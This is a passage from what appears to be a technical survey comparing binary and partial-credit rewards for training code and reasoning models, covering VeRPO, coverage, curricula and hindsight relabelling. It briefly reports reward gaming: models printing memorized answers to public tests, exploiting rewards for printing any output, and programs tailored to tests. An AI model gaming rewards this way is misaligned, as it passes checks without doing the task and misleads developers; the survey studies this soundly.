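Many developers use the binary reward because it is hard to earn without solving the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers rewarded only programs that passed every sampled test within a time limit. They wanted to keep the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests.

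*SWE-Master* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent that fixes faults in existing software. The rule gave 0 to any attempt that reached its length limit before the agent submitted its work, although about 24% of these attempts had fixed the fault.

The binary reward is weakest on hard problems, where a model may never pass every test. *MiMo* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi whose developers addressed this by adapting the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that gives points for each subtask of a problem. They had several models attempt each training problem, measured how often the resulting programs passed each test, and then sorted the tests into difficulty levels, each with its own share of the points. In their strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only by passing every test at that level and at all easier levels.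 In their soft scheme, each passed test earns an equal part of its level's points.

*RefineRL* (2026) counts how many tests a program passes, in order, before its first failure. It divides this count by the total number of tests and squares the result, so later tests add more to the reward. With ten tests, the first adds 0.01 and the last adds 0.19.

Suppose a problem has five easy tests (1 to 5) worth 0.2 in total, three medium ones (6 to 8) worth 0.3, and two hard ones (9 and 10) worth 0.5. Program P fails only tests 7 and 10. Program Q fails only tests 8, 9 and 10.

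| Reward | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fraction passed before the first failure | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The same fraction squared | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Difficulty levels, strict | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Difficulty levels, soft | 0.65 | 0.40 |

If a group contained only these two programs, the pass rate and the soft scheme would reinforce P, and RefineRL's reward would reinforce Q. The binary reward and the strict scheme would produce no update.

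Agents that modify software can also break features that used to work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives partial credit for the requested changes but no credit if any existing feature breaks. An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks on the requested changes scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails a single test of existing behaviour scores 0.

### Credit for programs that pass no tests

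Even the pass rate is sparse for a weak model, because most of its programs pass no tests. *CodeRL* (2022) therefore gave different rewards for different kinds of failure. A program received −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1 if it passed them all. *RLTF* (2023) added a reward of −0.3 plus 1.3 times the fraction of tests passed, as well as penalties for the lines that caused errors. Later work extended these penalties with reward models for individual lines.

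Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give credit in stages. T is the number of tests and k is the number passed.

| Furthest stage that the program reaches | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| Prints any output | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

They chose these stages after examining how existing models' programs failed. About 60% of the failed programs printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing. A typical program that printed nothing read a number and doubled it but never printed the result, so one more command would have fixed it.

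The drawback is that a program earns 0.6 for printing anything, even "hello" in response to every problem, and only 0.4 more for solving the whole problem. Models have exploited smaller rewards of this kind, including one of 0.2 in a project called Agnostics. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) also combines a score for tests with one for whether the code builds, but sets the amounts so that code can't earn a high reward just by building.

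The evidence for the staged reward is thin. Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested it on 20 problems. The best version, which continued from an earlier reinforcement learning run, wrote syntactically valid code for 12 problems, compared with 9 for a model trained only on example solutions. It passed at least one test on only one problem, and the other versions passed none. The reward also included a score from Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security flaws, but Bandit flagged nothing in any version's programs.

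In *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) tested models on 100 problems. A model trained first on a binary reward and then on partial credit wrote valid syntax 63% of the time. It passed at least one test on 9% of problems, though passing one test falls far short of solving a problem. Training on the binary reward alone made the model worse than the one trained on examples, and training on partial credit from the start gave valid syntax only 27% of the time. Partial credit therefore helped only after a binary-reward stage that was harmful by itself, which is hard to explain.

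### Faster at first, but no better in the end

Li and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the pass rate and the binary reward. They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from programming contests and interview practice, and tested them on 403 others. Training lasted 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. They changed only the reward within each comparison.

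They trained all three models with GRPO and one of them also with a second algorithm, RLOO. RLOO compares each program's reward with the average of the other rewards in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. R1-Distill-7B is a Qwen model trained on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the test results as percentages.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
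|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Training on the pass rate made almost no difference to single-attempt scores in three of the four comparisons and lowered the score by 2.2 points in the other. With 16 attempts, the models trained on it solved slightly fewer problems in every comparison, scoring 1.7 to 2.3 points lower.

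Each of these gaps is small enough to be due to chance. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solvable only after training on the binary reward and 8 only after training on the pass rate. About one time in five, 23 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. The binary reward did better at pass@16 in all four comparisons, but they aren't independent, because they use the same test problems and two of them use the same model. Still, they give no evidence that training on the pass rate helps.

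The two versions of R1-Distill-7B had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems, although a denser reward might be expected to help most with problems that a model rarely solves. In 16 attempts at each problem, both versions solved 2,650 problems at least once and both failed 774. Of the other 97 problems, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45.

The pass rate did speed up early learning under GRPO, but much less under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four programs in a group have pass rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if two had failed every test and two had passed them all. RLOO gives them −0.07 and +0.07, compared with −0.67 and +0.67 for two failures and two full successes. GRPO therefore learns much more from small differences in partial credit, whether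 or not those differences are meaningful.

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the pass-rate reward with R1-Distill-7B. One gave harder tests more weight, following MiMo. MiMo's developers did not publish every detail of their method, so Li and colleagues approximated it by having three models attempt each problem and using the results to sort its tests into easy, medium and hard. The resulting model scored 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, no better than the model trained with the plain pass rate.

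The other used the pass rate as a warm-up for the first 256 updates, much as a study called DELTA does, and the binary reward for the remaining 512. This gave 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the binary reward throughout. The early lead had no lasting benefit, but switching rewards avoided the loss at pass@16.

### Why the extra signal was of little use

The pass rate was fine-grained enough to be informative. In groups whose rewards differed, 47% of programs scored between zero and full marks. Li and colleagues therefore examined whether updates based on these scores made correct programs more likely.

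They took a model from early in training and selected 392 problems for which none of its 16 programs passed every test, but for which DeepSeek-R1 could write a correct program, y*. They applied one small GRPO update based on the pass rates of the 16 failed programs and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct one:

Δ = log π_new(y* | x) − log π_old(y* | x)

A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. For most problems, Δ was close to zero. With the binary reward, Δ would have been exactly zero because every program in these groups failed. When the researchers added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, Δ was clearly more positive under either reward, so the test could detect a useful update.

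They then applied a separate update for each failed program. In many groups, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the updates largely cancelled out.

One problem asked for a grid in which each number is the product of all the other numbers in the original grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program divided enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests but timed out on larger inputs. Another program used a more promising method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the pass rate reinforced the brute-force program and made the more promising one less likely.

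To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. It classed a program as helpful if it needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, ran too slowly or seemed tailored to the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both helpful and harmful programs.

In 116 of those 318 groups (36%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

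Across changes to the instructions and a trial of GPT-5.4 as the judge, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one in 29% to 37% of groups. The share of groups with conflicting advantages varied more, from 22% to 57%. The "helpful" and "harmful" labels are also debatable, because a program that uses a different algorithm from the reference may still be close to a correct solution of its own. In the other 202 groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one, so the pass rate is noisy but right more often than not.

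Single-update tests can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues rewarded individual steps in maths solutions and found that the resulting update pointed in nearly the same direction as an estimate of the ideal update (cosine similarity 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). Yet giving that reward a large weight left the model 12.4 points less accurate than training on final answers alone. The similarity stayed above 0.96 even while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Li and colleagues' test is easier to trust because full training runs produced the same result. But it measures only one correct program per problem, so it would miss an update that made a different correct program more likely.

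### The bias towards easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Binary* that the plain pass rate could do worse than the binary reward. They blame the number of easy tests, and their method, VeRPO, reweights the tests to correct for it.

Suppose a program's reward is a weighted sum over tests:

r = Σ w_j p_j

Here p_j is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails, and w_j is the weight of that test. For the pass rate, every weight is 1 divided by the number of tests. If ρ_j is the share of programs in the group that pass test j, the group's average reward is Σ w_j ρ_j. Subtracting it gives the advantage, before any division by the standard deviation:

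A = Σ w_j (p_j − ρ_j)

Passing test j instead of failing it raises the advantage by w_j, however hard the test is. With equal weights, a hard test counts no more than an easy one, and easy tests are usually far more numerous. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time before training. The figures for two other collections were 57% and 58%.

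A test that every program passes has no effect, because p_j and ρ_j are then both 1. The bias comes from tests that most programs pass but some fail, especially when one mistake makes a program fail many of them.

VeRPO calculates its weights from the current group:

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that fewer programs pass, and α, set to 2, controls how much more. N_j is roughly the number of tests about as hard as test j, including test j itself, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. More exactly,

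N_j = Σ_i exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_i)² / 2σ²)

where σ determines how close two pass rates must be to count as similar. A hundred equally easy tests each have an N of about 100, so together they count about as much as a single easy test.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of the group, and one hard test passed by 20%. Programs A and B both pass 90 of the easy tests, five fewer than average, but B also passes the hard test.

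| Weights | Each easy test | Hard test | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (pass rate) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Difficulty only | 0.150 | 0.670 | −0.88 | −0.21 |
| VeRPO | 0.0015 | 0.670 | −0.14 | +0.53 |

If tests are weighted only by difficulty, passing the hard test adds 0.8 × 0.670 = 0.54 to B's advantage, but passing five fewer easy tests than average subtracts 5 × 0.150 = 0.75. Training would then make B less likely, even though it passed a test that most of the group failed. VeRPO reduces the amount subtracted for the easy tests to less than 0.01.

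This correction assumes that passing rare tests is a sign of progress. In another VeRPO example, one program passes 90 of 100 easy tests and none of ten hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. VeRPO gives the second program about three times the reward, 0.41 against 0.13. That ranking may be right, but the second program fails half of the easy tests and could need a complete rewrite.

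Changing the weights cannot help with tests that every program in the group fails, because these tests, like those that every program passes, do not affect how the programs' rewards compare. If all 16 programs for the grid problem failed on the largest inputs, being slow would not lower the brute-force program's reward relative to the others.

### How much VeRPO gained

VeRPO adds its test-based advantage to an advantage computed from a binary reward. It is designed mainly for training in which the model gets up to four attempts at a problem and sees the test results after each one. Every attempt gets the same binary reward, which depends on whether the model eventually succeeds and is reduced slightly for each attempt used. The test-based reward is calculated separately for each attempt.

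Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, which averaged 104 tests each. They compared VeRPO with binary-reward GRPO and with AceCoder, which gets graded scores from a separate seven-billion-parameter reward model.

When the model had one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 1.26 points and AceCoder by 2.18 across six benchmarks. With up to four attempts, its average lead over the binary reward grew to 3.12 points. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Training with AceCoder collapsed after about 190 steps in this setting. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, VeRPO's average lead over the binary reward was 3.53 points.

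The next table shows which parts of VeRPO mattered. Scores are pass@1 percentages for Qwen3-8B with up to four attempts. LiveCodeBench is another set of contest problems.

| Reward used in training | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.7 | 28.1 |
| Binary, with standard GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.2 | 30.3 |
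| VeRPO's test weights alone | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| VeRPO's binary part with pass rate or difficulty weights | 35.1–35.8 | 30.6–32.0 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 |

VeRPO's binary part alone scores 34.7% on Codeforces, compared with 31.6% for standard GRPO, so about 3 points of the 8.83-point gain don't come from partial credit. Adding the plain pass rate or difficulty weights to the binary part raises the score by at most about one more point. Correcting for the number of easy tests raises it by nearly five more.

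VeRPO also reduced the share of silent groups from 60–70% to less than 25% for most of training. Rewarding the pass rate greatly reduced that share too but produced a worse model, so fewer silent groups can't explain the gain alone. Calculating the weights took 0.1 seconds per update, less than 0.02% of training time.

The 8.83-point gain may overstate the typical benefit. Codeforces had by far the largest gain, and a graph of performance during training shows a smaller gap there, about 40% versus 34%. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report repeating their training runs with different random seeds.

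*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) collects sequences of attempts in advance, cuts them off at different points, and trains the model to write the next program from each point. This newer method outperformed multi-turn training with either GRPO or VeRPO.

### Why the two studies disagree about weighting

Li and colleagues found no benefit from giving harder tests more weight, while Wang and colleagues found a substantial one. Their experiments differed in several ways.

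| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each problem | One | One, or up to four with feedback |
| Basis for judging a test's difficulty | Three models' results, fixed before training | The current group's results, updated throughout |
| Direct correction for the number of easy tests | No | Yes |
| Binary reward added to the weighted one | No | Yes |
| Division by the standard deviation | Yes | No |
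| Results reported for weighted tests | Pass@1 and pass@16 | Pass@1 |

The correction for the number of easy tests is the most likely explanation. Of the rewards Wang and colleagues tried, difficulty weights alone are closest to Li and colleagues' version, and they also gave mixed results. They did better than the standard binary reward on Codeforces but worse on LiveCodeBench and both parts of BigCodeBench. VeRPO's corrected weights did better than the binary reward on all of these, even when that reward wasn't added to them.

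The number of attempts probably matters too. VeRPO's average advantage with one attempt, the only setting Li and colleagues tested, was less than half its advantage with several. With several attempts, test scores also help with credit assignment because they show which attempt made progress, while the binary reward gives every attempt the same credit.

Dividing by the standard deviation is unlikely to be the main reason. When Wang and colleagues added that step to VeRPO, its Codeforces score fell from 40.4% to 38.1%, still well above the binary reward's 31.6%.

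Researchers could check VeRPO's weights quickly, without further training, by using them to rescore the programs from Li and colleagues' 392 groups and counting how often a harmful program still scores higher than the best helpful one. If that happened in about as many groups as before, the corrected weights would be no better as a measure of progress.

A full test would train the same models on the same problems, weighting the tests equally, by difficulty, and by VeRPO's method. It would try each weighting with and without an added binary reward, and with one attempt and four, alongside a purely binary baseline. It should report pass@16 as well as pass@1, because Li and colleagues found the most consistent losses at pass@16 and Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

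The experiment would also need many runs. Singh and colleagues used 54 and 60 random seeds to measure gains of 1.7 and 0.8 points from a different training method, and VeRPO's average gain with one attempt is between those two. If VeRPO's weights helped with a single attempt and difficulty weights did not, the number of easy tests would be the main problem with the pass rate. If VeRPO's weights helped only with four attempts, the benefit would come mostly from scoring each attempt separately, and the binary reward would remain the better choice for programs written in a single attempt.

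## How can a model learn a task it never solves?

A model can learn a task it never solves if something first raises its success rate above zero. Partial credit can do this when higher-scoring attempts are closer to a full solution. Giving the model easier versions of the task, starting it partway through a solution or showing it examples from a stronger model can also raise the success rate while the reward stays binary. Researchers disagree about whether a binary reward without such help ever teaches a language model anything new.

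### The case that training only makes old solutions more common

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the maths benchmark Minerva, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

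Suppose training makes a model more reliable on problem A, which it often solves, and less likely to find the rare solution to problem B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 50% | 95% |
| Success rate on B | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 26% | 48% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the AIME 2024 competition, a trained model could solve almost no problems that the original model couldn't. Lucky guesses don't explain the original model's successes. The researchers read its reasoning on the AIME problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. Lucky successes are even less likely in coding, where a program must pass every unit test.

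Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different one. A distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, though they suggest that better exploration or longer training might change this. Their models trained mostly on mixed collections of problems with a binary reward, and nearly all of the signal came from problems the models could already solve.

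### What coverage measures

The dispute turns on coverage, the model's chance of success before training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model π̂ with a reference π that answers well:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a random prompt and y is the reference's answer to it. This is the share of good answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the reference, so a low value is better.

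Suppose the reference always gives the one correct answer to each of two prompts. The model gives the first answer 5% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, so the ratios are 20 and 10,000. For N = 100, only the second ratio exceeds the limit, so Cov_100 is 0.5. If the model makes 100 attempts at each prompt and a verifier picks out any correct one, it solves the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Averaged over the two prompts, it falls short of the reference by about half, which matches Cov_100.

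*The Coverage Principle* proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this procedure, called best-of-N, to succeed. No such proof exists for GRPO, though some form of coverage is widely believed to be necessary. The study also found that a model's coverage can get worse while it gets better at predicting text, so a pretrained model that predicts text better isn't always a better starting point.

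Training changes a model's initial coverage. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole task about six times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on something else raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole task 2.8% of the time, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Before that training, the model could already do each step some of the time, but it almost never completed all ten. Whether completing them counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

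### A puzzle family that the model failed 128 times

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *RL Grokking Recipe* using DELTA, a set of programming tasks that includes puzzles no model could have seen before. The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the puzzles, in which a program can remove the colour at the front of a tape and branch on what it was, or add a colour at the end.

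In the HAS puzzle family, a program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue followed by three reds). Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, attempted each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and solved none. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

One failed program looked for a blue and then three reds, but rejected the tape as soon as any colour didn't match, so it accepted BRRR only at the start of a tape. A correct program has to go back and keep looking, as the model's program did after successful training.

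| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | The pass rate levelled off after about 100 updates, with almost no full solutions |
| Pass rate first, then binary | Full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible progress. The warm-up on the pass rate was useful even though it produced few solutions. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so about three groups with a success appear in every four updates. The binary reward can reinforce these successes, although progress is slow with so few.

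The pass rate probably levelled off because some poor programs score well. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which the sequence is absent, though it earns nothing under the binary reward.

The same long plateau and sudden rise appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS, and with Qwen3-4B on two other kinds of programming task. One was REGEX, a family of pattern-matching puzzles that Qwen3-4B could occasionally solve from the start. A warm-up of 100 updates made training on these puzzles faster and steadier. In a separate REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued long after the rise.

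Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau, which takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 updates took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Adding the model's earlier successes to later groups made the sudden rise come earlier but slowed the improvement after it. Showing the model its failed tests partway through an attempt also made the rise come earlier, but it made training less stable.

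A skill learned this way can extend to some kinds of new problems but not others. In another task, the model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, and trained with a binary reward on basic scenes. It then solved 70–85% of new basic scenes and 50–75% of slightly harder ones, but fewer than 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of scenes that combined two features it had met separately, such as a rotating container that also moves. It still solved almost none of the scenes specially arranged so that the balls' paths repeat perfectly.

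DELTA is strong evidence that reinforcement learning isn't limited to solutions the original model can find in 128 attempts. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' results for ordinary training, because the plain binary reward failed in DELTA too.

### A quotation and a competition problem

Clay and colleagues changed coverage directly. In their film-quotation task, the sparse reward required the exact line. The graded one used edit distance D, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn the model's text into the target:

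reward = 1 − D / (length of the longer text)

The target is "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get", which has 68 characters. A model that stops after "chocolates" is 36 characters short and gets 1 − 36/68 = 0.47. Under the sparse reward it gets 0.

The table shows how often each model produced the quotation.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After graded reward |
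|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These models differ in more than coverage, so the researchers also trained some of them towards or away from the quotation before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quotation, started at 42.8% after training towards it and reached 100% with either reward. Qwen2-7B started at 0% after training away from it and stayed there with either reward. Changing a single model's coverage therefore changed whether it learned the quotation. Partial credit helped when the quotation was rare, but it never helped a model that started at 0%.

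The second task was a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factorizes into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. The pair (0, 0) appears in both lists, so the answer is 118 − 1 = 117.

The sparse reward was 1 for answering 117. For the graded reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the duplicate pair. They were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The amounts increase to reward continuing past the early steps. Answering 118 earned 0.6 and answering 117 earned 1, with deductions for repeating steps or not giving a properly marked answer.

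| Starting model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Before training | After sparse reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model already solved the problem in about 5 of 128 attempts, and partial credit made that rare success common. This supports a narrower claim than the one Clay and colleagues make, that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the original model. The model that started at zero earned increasing partial credit until its average reward was about 0.6. The five milestones add up to 0.6, which is also the reward for the wrong answer 118, so the model may have learned everything except the last correction.

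The grader also contained much of the solution. The researchers wrote its milestones for this one problem, then trained and tested the model on the same problem. Writing such milestones for thousands of problems would require a worked solution to each, and a developer who had those solutions could train the model on them directly.

Low coverage isn't the only obstacle to learning from a sparse reward. Training succeeded on the quotation from a starting rate of 3.5%, but failed on the AIME problem in the time allowed, even though the starting rate there was slightly higher, at 3.9%.

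### When dense rewards are also zero

Some dense rewards don't help a model that always fails. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on a path-finding puzzle. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with a centre and several branches, and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of ten nodes each.

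They tried a simplified form of GRPO and three methods designed for sparse rewards. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress give credit for each step, and the third encourages varied attempts to raise the chance that one succeeds. All four solved a small version with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%. On the hard version, all four stayed at zero.

VinePPO has the model finish an answer several times from each point to estimate its chance of success, then credits each step with the change in that estimate. If every completion fails, the estimate stays at 0 and no step gets credit. The reward is dense in form, but it depends on some completions succeeding. Unit tests or an edit distance can still give two failed answers different scores, because they measure something other than the model's chance of full success.

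Rewarding Progress lets a different model complete the partial solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried two models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. At least half of the steps then got nonzero credit, but the model in training still learned nothing useful and often filled its answers with repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one in training. Some steps may be useful only to a model that can search the branches.

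### Mixing in easier problems

The method that worked was to change the training data. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier puzzles with the hard ones in equal proportions and kept the same algorithm and binary reward.

| Easier puzzles in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard puzzles? |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | No |
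| All three kinds | Yes |

On puzzles with two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. When branches had only two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never needed to follow a branch to the end and come back. Puzzles with five branches of five nodes required it to follow branches and backtrack. A model trained only on those puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones, so it no longer got zero reward on the hard puzzles.

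DELTA gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The two families were about equally difficult, but only REGEX led to near-complete success. REGEX programs look for patterns of colours, as HAS programs do, while programs in the other family treat a tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. An easier problem therefore has to share a method with the hard one to help. AlphaProof's variants of a theorem rely on the same overlap.

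It can be hard to know in advance which easier problems share the right method. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest including problems of every available difficulty, since the two unhelpful kinds of puzzle did no harm when mixed with the helpful kind. They tested this with one small model and one type of puzzle, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or programming.

### A ladder of difficulty

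Huang and colleagues explain why a mixture can work without anyone scheduling it from easy to hard. In their simplified transformer, a problem of length L requires L operations in the right order. They show that the gradient from such problems is roughly proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is approximately the model's chance of getting one step right. The first factor is tiny until the model is good at single steps, and the second shrinks once it has little left to learn.

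| Δ | Length 5 | Length 15 | Length 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | Practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

At first, only the short problems teach the model anything. As they raise Δ, the medium problems begin to contribute, and later the long ones do. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. (The table uses the same Δ for every length. In their model Δ is lower for longer problems, which makes large gaps harder to cross.)

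If the next problems are only a few times longer, the model starts learning from them while it is still learning from the shorter ones. If the gap is large, the model nearly solves the shorter problems before the longer ones give any signal, and a long plateau follows. In small experiments, progress moved from length 5 to 15 to 45. With a mixture of only lengths 5 and 35, success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

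The same pattern appeared when language models learned to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 updates. With a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, the model progressed steadily from easier to harder lengths. With only three, six and nine digits, it never learned the nine-digit problems.

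A model's size affects which gaps in difficulty it can cross. Qwen3-4B learned from five-digit or six-digit problems alone, and it also learned from a mixture of four-, six- and ten-digit problems. Multiplication is a favourable case because longer problems mostly repeat the same steps. A harder theorem may need an idea that no easier problem contains, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this case.

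### Starting from part of a solution

If no suitable easier problem exists, including part of a solution in the prompt can turn the original problem into one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If the prompt includes the first eight steps, it succeeds one time in four. Once training has raised its accuracy on the last two steps to 95% each, the prompt can leave out step eight, and the success rate starts at 0.5 × 0.95² = 45%. If every later stage goes the same way, the success rate on the full problem starts at about 32%.

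This applies Salimans and Chen's method for Montezuma's Revenge to text. Huang and colleagues mention two recent versions for language models, POPE and PrefixRL, which start the model from a prefix it did not write. The reward is still binary, but someone or something has to supply the beginning of a correct solution.

Complete solutions can also help, even in small numbers. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it solved rarely or never. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit. Next they trained it with ordinary GRPO, and they repeated the cycle three times.

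Across five models and three maths benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points. Standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, as distillation does, so the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning found the new methods on its own. But because each cycle used so few examples, the gain suggests that a model may need only a little help to get started.

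### Relabelling a failure as a success

Hindsight relabelling, introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017), lets a model learn from failed attempts without solutions or easier problems. After a failure, the model trains on the attempt as a success for a goal it would have achieved. Prakash and Buvanesh note that such attempts would otherwise provide no signal.

Suppose a robot has to push a puck exactly 30 cm, and its policy takes the target distance as an input.

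| Attempt | Original goal | Result | Original reward | Relabelled goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push with force 4 | 30 cm | 20 cm | 0 | 20 cm | 1 |
| Push with force 5 | 30 cm | 25 cm | 0 | 25 cm | 1 |

The robot has never reached 30 cm, but it now has two correct examples of how to reach a given distance. If its policy learns the pattern of 5 cm per unit of force, it will try a force of 6 and succeed, even though the reward is binary throughout.

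Relabelling works only if the result of a failure is a meaningful goal in its own right and nearby goals need similar actions. Some programming tasks nearly meet these conditions. The failed HAS program described earlier accepted a tape only if it started with BRRR, which is correct for a puzzle in another Manufactoria family, where the tape must start with a given sequence. Relabelling is harder in mathematics. The answer 118 to the AIME problem is wrong, and turning it into a success would require writing a different question whose answer is 118.

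### What partial credit has to track

A warm-up on the pass rate greatly improved the results on HAS but made no lasting difference on the ordinary coding problems that Li and colleagues used. There are three likely reasons.

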